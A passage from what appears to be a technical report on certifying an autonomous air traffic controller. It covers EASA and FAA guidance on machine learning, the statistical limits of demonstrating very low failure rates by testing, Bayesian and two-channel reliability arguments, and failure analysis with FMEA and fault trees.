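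The next step is data management, in which the developer sets requirements for the accuracy, completeness and labelling of the data, checks that the data represents the whole domain, and keeps separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. Each photograph in a set of runway signs has a correct label, but a record of air traffic has only the instruction that one controller gave, when two or three other instructions might have been just as good. Controllers also prevent most dangerous situations from developing, so the record contains very few of the situations in which a wrong instruction would matter most. A developer could create more in a simulator, but would then have to show that the simulator was accurate.

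The developer trains the model before the system enters service, and the model does not change afterwards. The developer records the data, software, computers and settings used to produce each version, so that an investigator can trace a fault to its origin. If the developer wants to use the training process as evidence of safety, the training tools must be qualified. EASA prefers applicants to rely on those tools as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model.

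The developer must then show that the model generalises, which means that it performs on new data about as well as on the data used to build it. EASA asks for a measurable limit on the difference. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple one. If the developer tests a finished model on n independent cases from the intended domain, then the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than ε with a probability of at most:

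e^(−2nε²)

The developer needs about 23,000 cases to be 99% confident that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one. That would be a respectable result for a tool that advises a controller, but an uncertainty of one wrong decision in a hundred is very large for a system that issues clearances.

The inequality also requires independent cases, which air traffic does not easily provide. A controller's decisions during one afternoon involve many of the same aircraft, and each instruction changes the traffic the controller faces next. A model can perform well on recorded situations and still perform poorly in operation, because its earlier instructions lead it into situations that human controllers would have avoided. A test on recorded decisions would not reveal this failure, so the developer would have to let the model control simulated traffic for long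 periods.

Robustness is a separate property, which means that small changes in the input, such as a radar error of a tenth of a mile, should not make a safe instruction unsafe. The developer of a model that recognises signs can require the same answer before and after the change, but this would be too strict for a controller. If turning AEU666 left and turning it right are both safe, changing from one to the other does no harm unless the system keeps switching. The requirement therefore has to be about the resulting separation between aircraft, which takes more work to check than whether two answers match.

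The last step is to implement the trained model faithfully. Developers train models on powerful computers and often run them on smaller ones, sometimes with less precise numbers. They must document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that testers cannot show this by examining the hardware and software items separately, and have to check the model running in the complete system. A later change of computer requires a new analysis, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

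EASA adds two requirements to these steps. The first is explainability, with different explanations for engineers and investigators than for the people who use the system. At EASA's level 3B, no controller is present to use an explanation, so the explanations for engineers and investigators matter most. The second requirement is to record and monitor the system in service, with thresholds set in advance, to check that the design assumptions still hold.

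If all this leaves too much uncertainty, EASA expects an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that can hand control to a conventional backup. This layer can compensate for gaps in explainability and learning assurance but not for an incomplete safety assessment. EASA considers it more likely to be necessary as autonomy and criticality increase, and an autonomous air traffic controller would be at the top of both scales.

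### EASA's limit on critical learned functions

An applicant could not use EASA's 2024 guidance to put a learned controller into service at AL 1, even after completing every step. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially not accept applications whose learned parts contained items at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3. IDAL is the Design Assurance Level of an individual piece of software or hardware. EASA set this limit because it had little experience applying the guidance and because some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels had no agreed means of compliance. It promised to revisit the limit as it gained experience.

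The limit is stricter on the ground than in the air. The rule allows learned functions at DAL C but not at AL 3 or SWAL 2, although EASA's table puts all three in the same column. A learned function whose failure would have a major effect could therefore qualify on an aircraft but not in a control centre. EASA does not explain the difference in the rule.

An applicant could not easily avoid the limit by dividing the function. Designers can sometimes build a Level A aircraft function from two independent items developed at Level B, but EASA refuses learned items at Level B as well. It also does not allow a lower level for an item merely because it is part of a larger learned component. The limit applies regardless of autonomy, so a 1A tool that only displays information could still be too critical to qualify.

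EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives and applies it to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents. The paper is not law, so the limit is what EASA will accept for now, and the agency could change that limit without new legislation.

EASA has since published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, on 10 November 2025, and a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the NPA covers assistance to humans and human-AI teaming (Levels 1 and 2) and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general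 framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's announcements do not make clear whether either text keeps the 2024 limit. Its summary of the NPA, its June announcement of the third issue and its September conference paper describe the scope of the new texts, but none mentions the limit or a change to it. An applicant would be unwise to treat this omission as permission to exceed the limit.

The answer makes little difference for an autonomous controller, because the NPA does not cover Level 3 and so would not provide for a 3B system even if it had dropped the limit. The third issue explores Level 3, but it is proposed guidance, not a rule under which an authority could approve a system.

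*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a new idea in the third issue, under which EASA might lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system makes operations safer overall. This would address a reasonable complaint that the usual process counts the harm a system could do when it fails but ignores the accidents it could prevent. However, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, which are the ones that put an autonomous controller at AL 1.

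The same post describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system emulates a watchful human when nobody is present. This would give a 3B controller something like a supervisor, but the developer would have to certify a second critical system, which would raise the same difficulties if it also used a trained model.

### The American approach and the joint standard

The FAA's published guidance on AI contains no equivalent limit. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in 2024, sets out principles and plans. Under it, developers should use existing safety requirements and methods except where these prove inadequate. The roadmap covers AI in aircraft and related systems for operations in flight, so its methods would need some adaptation for a control centre. The FAA is preparing a separate AI strategy that includes its own work as an air traffic service.

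Under its principles, the FAA expects different assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which adapts during operation. It also wants to begin with lower-risk uses and develop its methods from experience. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will be for fixed models. A controller that adjusted itself every night to the day's traffic would be much further from approval, because the system in service would no longer be the one the developer had tested.

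The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person. It argues that when automation takes over a human task, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer. In air traffic control, this would be a large shift. A human controller can be retrained or lose a licence after a bad decision, but the organisations that designed, approved and maintained an autonomous system would be responsible for its decisions.

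The first means of compliance that the FAA accepted for a neural network was for a DAL D function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. Collins Aerospace proposed the function, which uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA's acceptance was for that case, and the network still had to meet the normal requirements for DAL D.

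This is a real but narrow precedent. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can measure any difference between the two. A learned air traffic controller has no existing algorithm to be compared with. The network's function also has to meet only 26 of DO-178C's objectives, and a bad recommendation normally wastes fuel.

Europe and the United States hope to agree on a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A committee of manufacturers, authorities and universities has worked on it since 2019, and it covers aircraft and ground systems. The draft presented in August 2025 applied to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only to models that do not change in service. The highest assurance levels it covered were DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. If the safety assessment gave a higher level, the developer could not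 use the standard at all.

The draft would therefore accept learned ground functions at AL 3 and SWAL 2, levels at which EASA refused them in 2024. That would help with tools for human controllers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A or B.

The standard is also late. The first ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The committee has yet to write guidance for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying actions and receiving a score. This technique suits air traffic control better than copying recorded instructions, because the score can reflect how the whole situation turned out. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would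 require is due in June 2027, and a second issue of the standard is to cover it.

Publication may not settle the matter, because the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the finished product. The FAA wants evidence of properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. This criticism has some merit for Level A. DO-178C can rely on process because each step produces something that a reviewer can read and judge. Reviewers can't judge a trained model by reading its weights, even if the training run was well documented.

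### Controllers built from rules or optimisation

A developer could avoid most of these problems by not using a trained model. In a rule-based controller, engineers write down what to do in each kind of situation, and each rule becomes a requirement with its own code and tests, so the ordinary process applies. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards approaches based on explicit knowledge.

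An optimising controller lists possible instructions, discards those that break a safety constraint and chooses the cheapest of the rest. For BAW123 and AEU666, suppose it considers three:

| Instruction | Smallest predicted distance | Meets the minimum? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAW123 climbs now | 3 miles and 0 feet | No | 0 |
| BAW123 stops 1,000 feet below AEU666 | 3 miles and 1,000 feet | Yes | 6 |
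| AEU666 turns behind BAW123, which climbs | 7 miles and 0 feet | Yes | 4 |

The cost formula combines extra distance with the penalty for leaving an aircraft at the wrong level. A reviewer can trace the system's rejection of the first option to the separation requirement and its choice of the third to the cost formula. If the formula is poor, flights may waste fuel, but the separation requirement still keeps them apart as long as the predictions are correct.

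These controllers have their own weaknesses at Level A. A search through possible instructions can take much longer in heavy traffic. Forty aircraft with ten possible instructions each have 10⁴⁰ combinations, far more than any search could cover, so the developer must limit the search and provide a safe result if time runs out. The predictions also depend on winds and climb rates that may be wrong. Above all, DO-178C requires the developer to show that the code meets its requirements, but somebody still has to write requirements that cover everything a human controller does, including the storms, emergencies and misunderstood calls that people handle by judgement. A rule-based system could meet every DO-178C objective and still lack a rule for a situation it encounters.

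EASA's AI guidance may cover an optimising controller even if it uses no machine learning. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list search and optimisation methods under logic- and knowledge-based AI, and include conflict detection and resolution among the uses for air traffic. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the third issue of the guidance excludes traditional programs in which people write every rule and can trace it. An optimiser is hard to classify from these descriptions, because people write all its code but not its individual decisions. The developer would need to ask EASA how it classifies the design before choosing a process.

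ACAS X, the new collision avoidance system, suggests how a computed policy can remain open to inspection. Its developers used an optimisation method to calculate in advance the value of each possible manoeuvre in a very large number of encounters, and stored the results in tables. Nobody wrote the entries by hand, but engineers can examine them and check that the program reads them correctly. Christensen and colleagues put the original tables, which covered encounters between an aircraft and one intruder, at hundreds of gigabytes. A table for twenty aircraft would be impossibly large, so a controller for a whole sector would have to calculate its decisions as the traffic developed.

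The most practical design may combine the approaches, with a trained model suggesting instructions and conventional software developed to AL 1 checking that each one keeps aircraft separated before sending it. The certification case would then depend mainly on whether the checker could catch every dangerous suggestion and what would happen when it rejected them all.

### Large language models

A large language model, trained on text to produce text, could in principle read a description of the traffic and reply with a clearance. EASA classes such models as hybrid AI in its slides, and the proposed third issue covers them. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that off-the-shelf models could be acceptable under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation. Those limits are least likely to allow a function at AL 1.

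Language models make several of the earlier problems worse. They commonly have billions of weights. A company that buys a finished model usually cannot see its training data, so it could not show that the data was complete or correct for air traffic control. The supplier may replace the model with a new version, and each replacement would require new evidence. Many models also generate text partly at random. A developer can turn off the randomness, but a slight change in the wording of the input may still change the answer.

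The draft joint standard would not help, because it covers only supervised learning up to AL 3, and developers train most current language models partly by reinforcement learning. EASA is still exploring the subject, and its September 2026 conference included a session on research into language models and reinforcement learning.

A learned model might have the smaller role of converting a pilot's spoken request into one of a fixed set of messages, which conventional software would ask the pilot to confirm before acting. This limits the damage from nonsensical output, but not from a plausible mistake. If the model converted "flight level 310" to "flight level 350" and the pilot confirmed without listening closely, the controller would be working from the wrong level. The function could therefore still be assigned a high assurance level.

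Language models may be more useful for writing the software than for controlling the aircraft. A model could draft low-level requirements, code and tests for a rule-based controller, and engineers could trace, review and test the results as if a person had written them. EASA accepts in its September paper that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. At Level A, people or qualified tools would have to do a great deal of this checking. Using the same model to write the code and the tests could also undermine their independence, because the model could make the same mistake about a requirement in both, and every test would still pass.

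## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

Reviewers can't judge a trained controller by reading it, and they can miss mistakes even in ordinary code. A developer might therefore hope to show by testing alone that failures are rare enough, either by trying every possible situation or by running the system for long enough without a failure.

Trying every situation is out of the question. Suppose a tester divides a sector into 100 by 100 positions, with 40 levels, 36 headings and 10 speeds. One aircraft then has:

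100 × 100 × 40 × 36 × 10 = 1.44 × 10⁸ possible states

Twenty aircraft have (1.44 × 10⁸)²⁰, or about 10¹⁶³, combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10¹³⁷ years. Treating the aircraft as interchangeable still leaves about 10¹⁴⁵ combinations. The grid is also too coarse for the tester to reliably tell a gap of 4.9 miles from one of 5.1, because each position is a mile wide in a sector 100 miles across. The count leaves out weather, radio faults, what pilots do and which instructions the system has already given. Most of these combinations would never occur in real traffic, but nobody has a list of the ones that would.

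### Hours without a failure

The alternative is to run the system on a sample of realistic traffic and count failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with confidence C that the rate is no higher than λ, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 1 − C, which gives:

T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

For 95% confidence, the test must last about three times (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3) the average time between failures that the claim allows. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore requires about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing.

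| Failure rate claimed, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One installation | A hundred installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

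Counting flight hours shortens the test, because a control centre handles many aircraft at once. Showing that a system meets EUROCONTROL's limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour requires about 190 million flight hours without an accident. Europe's ten million flights a year, at an hour and a half each, produce about 15 million flight hours, so the test would take all European traffic for 13 years. A single sector with twenty aircraft in it day and night would need 1,100 years. This limit covers air traffic management as a whole. If one hazard may use only a hundredth of it, the test would take 1,300 years of European traffic. Even the 13-year test would not be a trial, because the system would already be controlling every flight in Europe.

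### After a failure or a change

If one failure occurs during the test, the tester can continue, but the 3 in the calculation becomes 4.74. The test for 10⁻⁹ per hour then takes 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion, and the European test takes about 20 years instead of 13. These figures assume that the developer attributes the failure to chance and doesn't change the system, which an authority would be unlikely to accept after a collision.

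After a failure in testing, the developer would correct the fault, which creates a new version of the software. On a strict view, the count of failure-free hours then returns to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why it is hard to be more lenient. A correction can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. To be as confident as before, the developer would have to know that the correction had added nothing harmful, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to find out is to run the new version for a long time.

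Routine updates cause the same difficulty. If a centre changed its software once a year, each version would collect at most 8,766 hours of operation, enough to support a claimed failure rate of about 3 in 10,000 per hour, which is some 300,000 times higher than 10⁻⁹.

### Why debugging and duplication do not help

Butler and Finelli of NASA made the best-known case against proving such low failure rates by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

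They then considered whether a developer could reach the target failure rate by debugging. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as testers find and fix faults, and then extend the curve. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability had dropped from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Estimates of the time to find that last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years across the six programs in the experiment.

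Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold, probably because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

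Even a perfect test result supports a weaker prediction than most people expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will survive another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a billion faultless hours, the observer should give only even odds on the next billion.

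Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and have the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the teams may make related mistakes, so the true figure could be once in ten million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure in either case, so the developer could believe the system is a thousand times more reliable than it is.

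Littlewood and Strigini accept that software might meet such a target, but nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. They also defend the target as reasonable, because each aircraft has many critical systems. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of a single such failure in 30 years.

### Counting what is known before the test

An assessor usually has some opinion of a system before testing it. For example, the developer may have verified parts of the design, or similar systems may have good records. Bayesian statistics combines these prior beliefs with the test results. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact prior beliefs, and nobody can justify a full probability distribution over failure rates.

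Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed for self-driving cars, the assessor states only a belief θ that the system meets a strict engineering goal. The method then searches all the sets of beliefs that agree with this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. When the goal is much stricter than the claim and the test is free of failures, the formula reduces to:

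T ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − C)θ)] ÷ λ

To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than a human driver, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues need 69 million if the assessor was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than that, but 476 million if the assessor was only 10% sure. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same formula gives:

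| Belief before the test that the strict goal is met | Failure-free time for one installation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 590,000 years |
| 50% | 340,000 years |
| 90% | 85,000 years |
| 94% | 22,000 years |

Most of the saving comes from the prior belief. If that belief were 95%, the assessor would need no testing, because the assumptions would already contain the conclusion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) similarly argues that, for cars, choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads. An assessor of an autonomous air traffic controller would therefore need grounds for a prior belief of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A trained model alone would give the assessor little reason to be so confident.

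A failure also greatly increases the amount of testing the method requires. For a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, an assessor with a 90% prior belief needs 3.9 billion miles if one death occurs, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure rate equally likely. In the worst case that fits the assessor's belief, the car is either almost incapable of causing a death or just below the acceptable standard, so a single death is strong evidence that it is below the standard.

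The method lets an assessor count some of the old software version's evidence toward a new version. Suppose version A has completed the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. B can need more miles than A did because the assessor had a strong belief about A itself and has only a weaker one about how B compares with A. A provider updating its controller would therefore benefit from making small changes and arguing convincingly that they made the controller no worse.

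Moving an unchanged system to a new place raises a similar problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car tested in winter and then driven in summer. If an assessor is 90% sure that summer conditions are no more dangerous, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Evidence from a quiet sector would presumably be worth even less in a busy one, because the assessor could not claim that the busy sector was at least as easy.

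These calculations treat each mile or hour as independent of the others, but successive hours of air traffic seldom are. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that claims can also be dangerously optimistic when a log records that a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. The log for an autonomous controller would have to distinguish a missed conflict from an unnecessary turn.

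Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most conservative starting belief for one claim may not be the most conservative for another. An assessor who worked out the worst case for the average failure rate and then reused it to predict a year without failures could therefore be too optimistic.

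### A backup that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe it had no design faults.

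Let a be the probability that the complex channel fails when called upon, and b the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty backup, namely that it fails every time the main channel does. The system can then fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect does not depend on the situation of the moment, so an assessor who knows the two probabilities may multiply them. A third term, c, covers mistakes common to both channels, such as a wrong requirement:

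probability of failure per demand ≤ c + a × b

They think it is feasible to show by testing that a is as low as about 10⁻⁴. If b were 10⁻³, the product ab would be 10⁻⁷. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for c, which would be a hundred times larger than ab.

Applied to air traffic, the result is still far from 10⁻⁹. Suppose a sector produces ten conflicts an hour and each one is a demand on the system. With c at 10⁻⁵, the system would leave a conflict unresolved about once in 10,000 hours, a little more than a year. If assessors accepted 10⁻⁷ for c, which Littlewood and Rushby think plausible for some systems, this would happen about once in 500,000 hours. Only some unresolved conflicts would end in a collision, but the gap would still be large.

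The comparison with a reactor also has a weakness. A nuclear backup can make the reactor safe by recognising danger and shutting it down, but an air traffic backup would have to keep separating aircraft. That makes it more complicated, so it is harder to believe that such a backup would be perfect. The argument is most useful for a small checker with a narrow task, if engineers can prove it does that task correctly.

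### Can a process or a service record justify a number?

Authorities already approve Level A software based on how it was developed, without billions of hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aircraft software standard of the time, whose writers had looked for ways to estimate the probability of remaining errors and found none reliable enough for certification. Littlewood and Strigini think the standard requires a very low failure probability but, because nobody can demonstrate one, accepts a different and insufficient kind of evidence.

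A good record for the process would help only a little. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one will also succeed is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system will fall short, and after a hundred, the chance for the next system is about 1%. A system also counts as a success only if it achieved the extreme reliability required, which takes many years of service to find out. The US National Academies wrote that "even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software."

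Service experience is more encouraging. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the flight control systems of the Airbus fleets have been used heavily, apparently with no critical failure where designers used diverse software. They attribute a 2008 accident to an A330 near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data, which had no diverse backup. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need 200 years without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence. Twenty years would support about 10⁻⁸. Such a record would be good evidence for that software in those aircraft, but much weaker evidence for another company's new program for controlling a whole sector.

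Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject with a better way to understand what a strict process achieves. Reviews, traces and tests aim to remove every fault, so they support a belief that the software has no faults, rather than a belief that it fails at some particular low rate. An assessor might reasonably be 99% sure that a program is free of dangerous faults. But if it does have them, it could fail every month, so being 99% sure does not convert into a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

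Some engineers conclude that putting numbers on design faults does more harm than good because it wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Others argue that the standards are right not to ask for a number nobody can prove. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the choice between two certification methods depends on which one leads to fewer accidents, which is itself a question about probability. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

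An authority could continue to accept the development process for a conventional controller without a numerical failure rate, but it would probably require one for a learned controller. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to give machine-learned components numerical safety targets as well as assurance levels. His example is a system that warns pilots about "no entry" signs at airports. Its failure has a minor effect, so the limit on missed signs is about 2 in 10,000 flights. About 15,000 flights without a miss would support that limit at 95% confidence, which a manufacturer could manage. For a function whose failure is catastrophic, the limit would be a million times stricter and would take about 15 billion flights to support.

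### Finding rare failures sooner

Most hours of air traffic are uneventful, so a tester who samples them at random spends nearly all the time watching the controller do easy work. Importance sampling makes rare events common in a simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each simulated failure counts with a weight:

weight = probability of the events in reality ÷ probability in the simulation

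Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction once in 10,000 encounters, and altitude data is missing equally often and independently. Both happen together once in 100 million encounters. The tester raises each to one in ten, so that they coincide about 100 times in 10,000 simulated encounters. If the controller loses separation in 50 of those, the estimate is:

(50 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter

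Ten thousand runs have measured a risk that would otherwise take billions of runs. But the estimate is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are. If pilots mishear ten times as often as assumed, the true risk is ten times higher. If the dangerous combination involves something the tester did not think to make more common, the simulation may never produce it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that such methods typically depend on detailed data or validated simulation models.

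Adaptive stress testing searches for failures more directly. A second program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as a slow pilot, a gust or a radar error, and receives a higher score when a likely series of disturbances leads to a failure. Over many attempts, it learns which sequences are most dangerous. In 2015, Ritchie Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X and found simulated encounters in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other despite the system's advice. Developers can use such results to decide what to fix. They can't use them to estimate a failure rate, because the search is designed to avoid ordinary traffic, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

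The remaining option is to run ordinary traffic much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli noticed that this could work for systems that receive inputs slowly. With one input a minute and a tenth of a second to test each, their 1.14 million years of testing would fall to 1,900, or about ten weeks if spread over 10,000 computers. They set such systems aside because they were interested in flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, and they warned that slow systems often need longer for each calculation. Air traffic control is closer to the slow systems, since radar positions arrive every few seconds and most aircraft go for minutes without a new instruction.

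A thousand computers, each simulating a sector a thousand times faster than real time, would together simulate a million hours every hour. They would complete 3 billion hours in about four months and could repeat the test after a software change. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides if each answer is right. Checking the answers is easier for an automated controller, because a program can measure the distance between simulated aircraft and detect every loss of separation. The test equipment is harder to trust. If the simulator leaves out a kind of event that occurs once in a million hours, and the controller handles that event badly, the real failure rate is about one per million hours, even if the controller completes billions of simulated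 hours without a failure.

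## What would a failure analysis of automated control have to cover?

Failure analysis is an organised search for rare events that a simulator might leave out, and it starts long before the system is ready to test. CAAK's *SAM Preliminary System Safety Assessment* (2015), guidance that Kosovo's aviation authority adopted from EUROCONTROL, is part of a three-phase method. Engineers first identify the hazards and set safety targets, then examine whether the proposed design could meet those targets, and finally check the system itself. They use several techniques because each misses problems that another can find.

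### One failure at a time

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts of a system, write down how each could fail and work out what would happen next. A full analysis of an automated controller would have thousands of entries. These seven cover its main functions:

| Function | Failure | Effect on traffic | How the system could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | An aircraft disappears from the data | The system plans around an old position | No update for several seconds |
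| Surveillance | An altitude is wrong but plausible | Two aircraft at the same level appear separated | Comparison with another source |
| Trajectory prediction | The assumed climb rate is too high | BAW123 is still climbing when AEU666 arrives | Comparison of actual and predicted height |
| Conflict resolution | The search runs out of time | Both aircraft continue towards each other | A timer |
| Conflict resolution | A turn avoids one aircraft but not another | A new conflict with less time to solve it | A separate check of each instruction |
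| Data link or voice | The instruction reaches nobody, or the wrong crew | The conflict remains, or another aircraft turns | A missing or incorrect readback |
| Handover | The next sector receives the wrong level | Two sectors plan for different paths | Comparison of both sectors' records |

An aircraft with a wrong altitude in the data is more dangerous than one missing from the data. Suppose AEU666 is at 31,000 feet but reports 32,000. The system clears BAW123 to 31,000 feet, which puts both aircraft at the same altitude while the data show a safe 1,000 feet between them. No alarm sounds because every value is plausible. If AEU666 disappeared from the data instead, the system would at least detect a problem.

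FMEA covers failures one at a time. Because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophic condition, a well-designed system should lose two aircraft only when several things go wrong together, and FMEA is poor at finding such combinations.

### Combinations that end in a collision

A fault tree works backwards from the accident. At each step, engineers ask what could cause the event above. If any one of several causes would be enough, they join them with an OR gate and add their probabilities if these are small. If all the causes must occur together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities if the causes are independent.

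A mid-air collision happens only if the controller, the ground alert, TCAS and the pilots' lookout all fail, and the aircraft don't miss each other by chance. The probabilities below are illustrative. They apply to one conflict and assume that the ground alert goes directly to the cockpit.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Surveillance data is wrong or missing | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The prediction misses the conflict | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
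| The system finds no safe instruction | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The crew does not receive or follow the instruction, and the system does not correct this in time | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Controller fails (sum of the four rows above) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ground alert fails | 0.01 |
| TCAS fails, or the crew responds wrongly | 0.1 |
| Pilots do not see the other aircraft in time | 0.3 |
| The aircraft collide instead of passing each other | 0.01 |

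The probability of a collision is then:

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per conflict

With ten conflicts an hour, this comes to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. The limit worked out earlier for one hazard in a centre with twenty aircraft was 3.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the design just passes. It passes partly because the tree includes failure rates for prediction and resolution, which are software and would not normally be assigned any.

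### When one fault defeats several protections

The multiplication also assumed that the ground alert fails independently of the controller. In many designs, both would use the same surveillance data. If that data shows AEU666 at the wrong height, the controller misses the conflict and the alert stays silent for the same reason. For this one cause, the alert's failure probability is 1 instead of 0.01, and the chance that both ground functions fail becomes:

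(9 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01) + (1 × 10⁻⁵ × 1) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵

With independent failures it was 10⁻⁶. The risk of collision therefore rises about elevenfold, although no component has become less reliable.

TCAS can be affected too, because it learns the other aircraft's altitude from the same transponder that reports to the ground. Suppose a tenth of the bad data comes from a transponder reporting the wrong height, and TCAS always fails in those cases:

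| Assumption | Collisions per hour of operation |
|---|---|
| All protections fail independently | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Bad data also defeats the ground alert | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A tenth of the bad data also defeats TCAS | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

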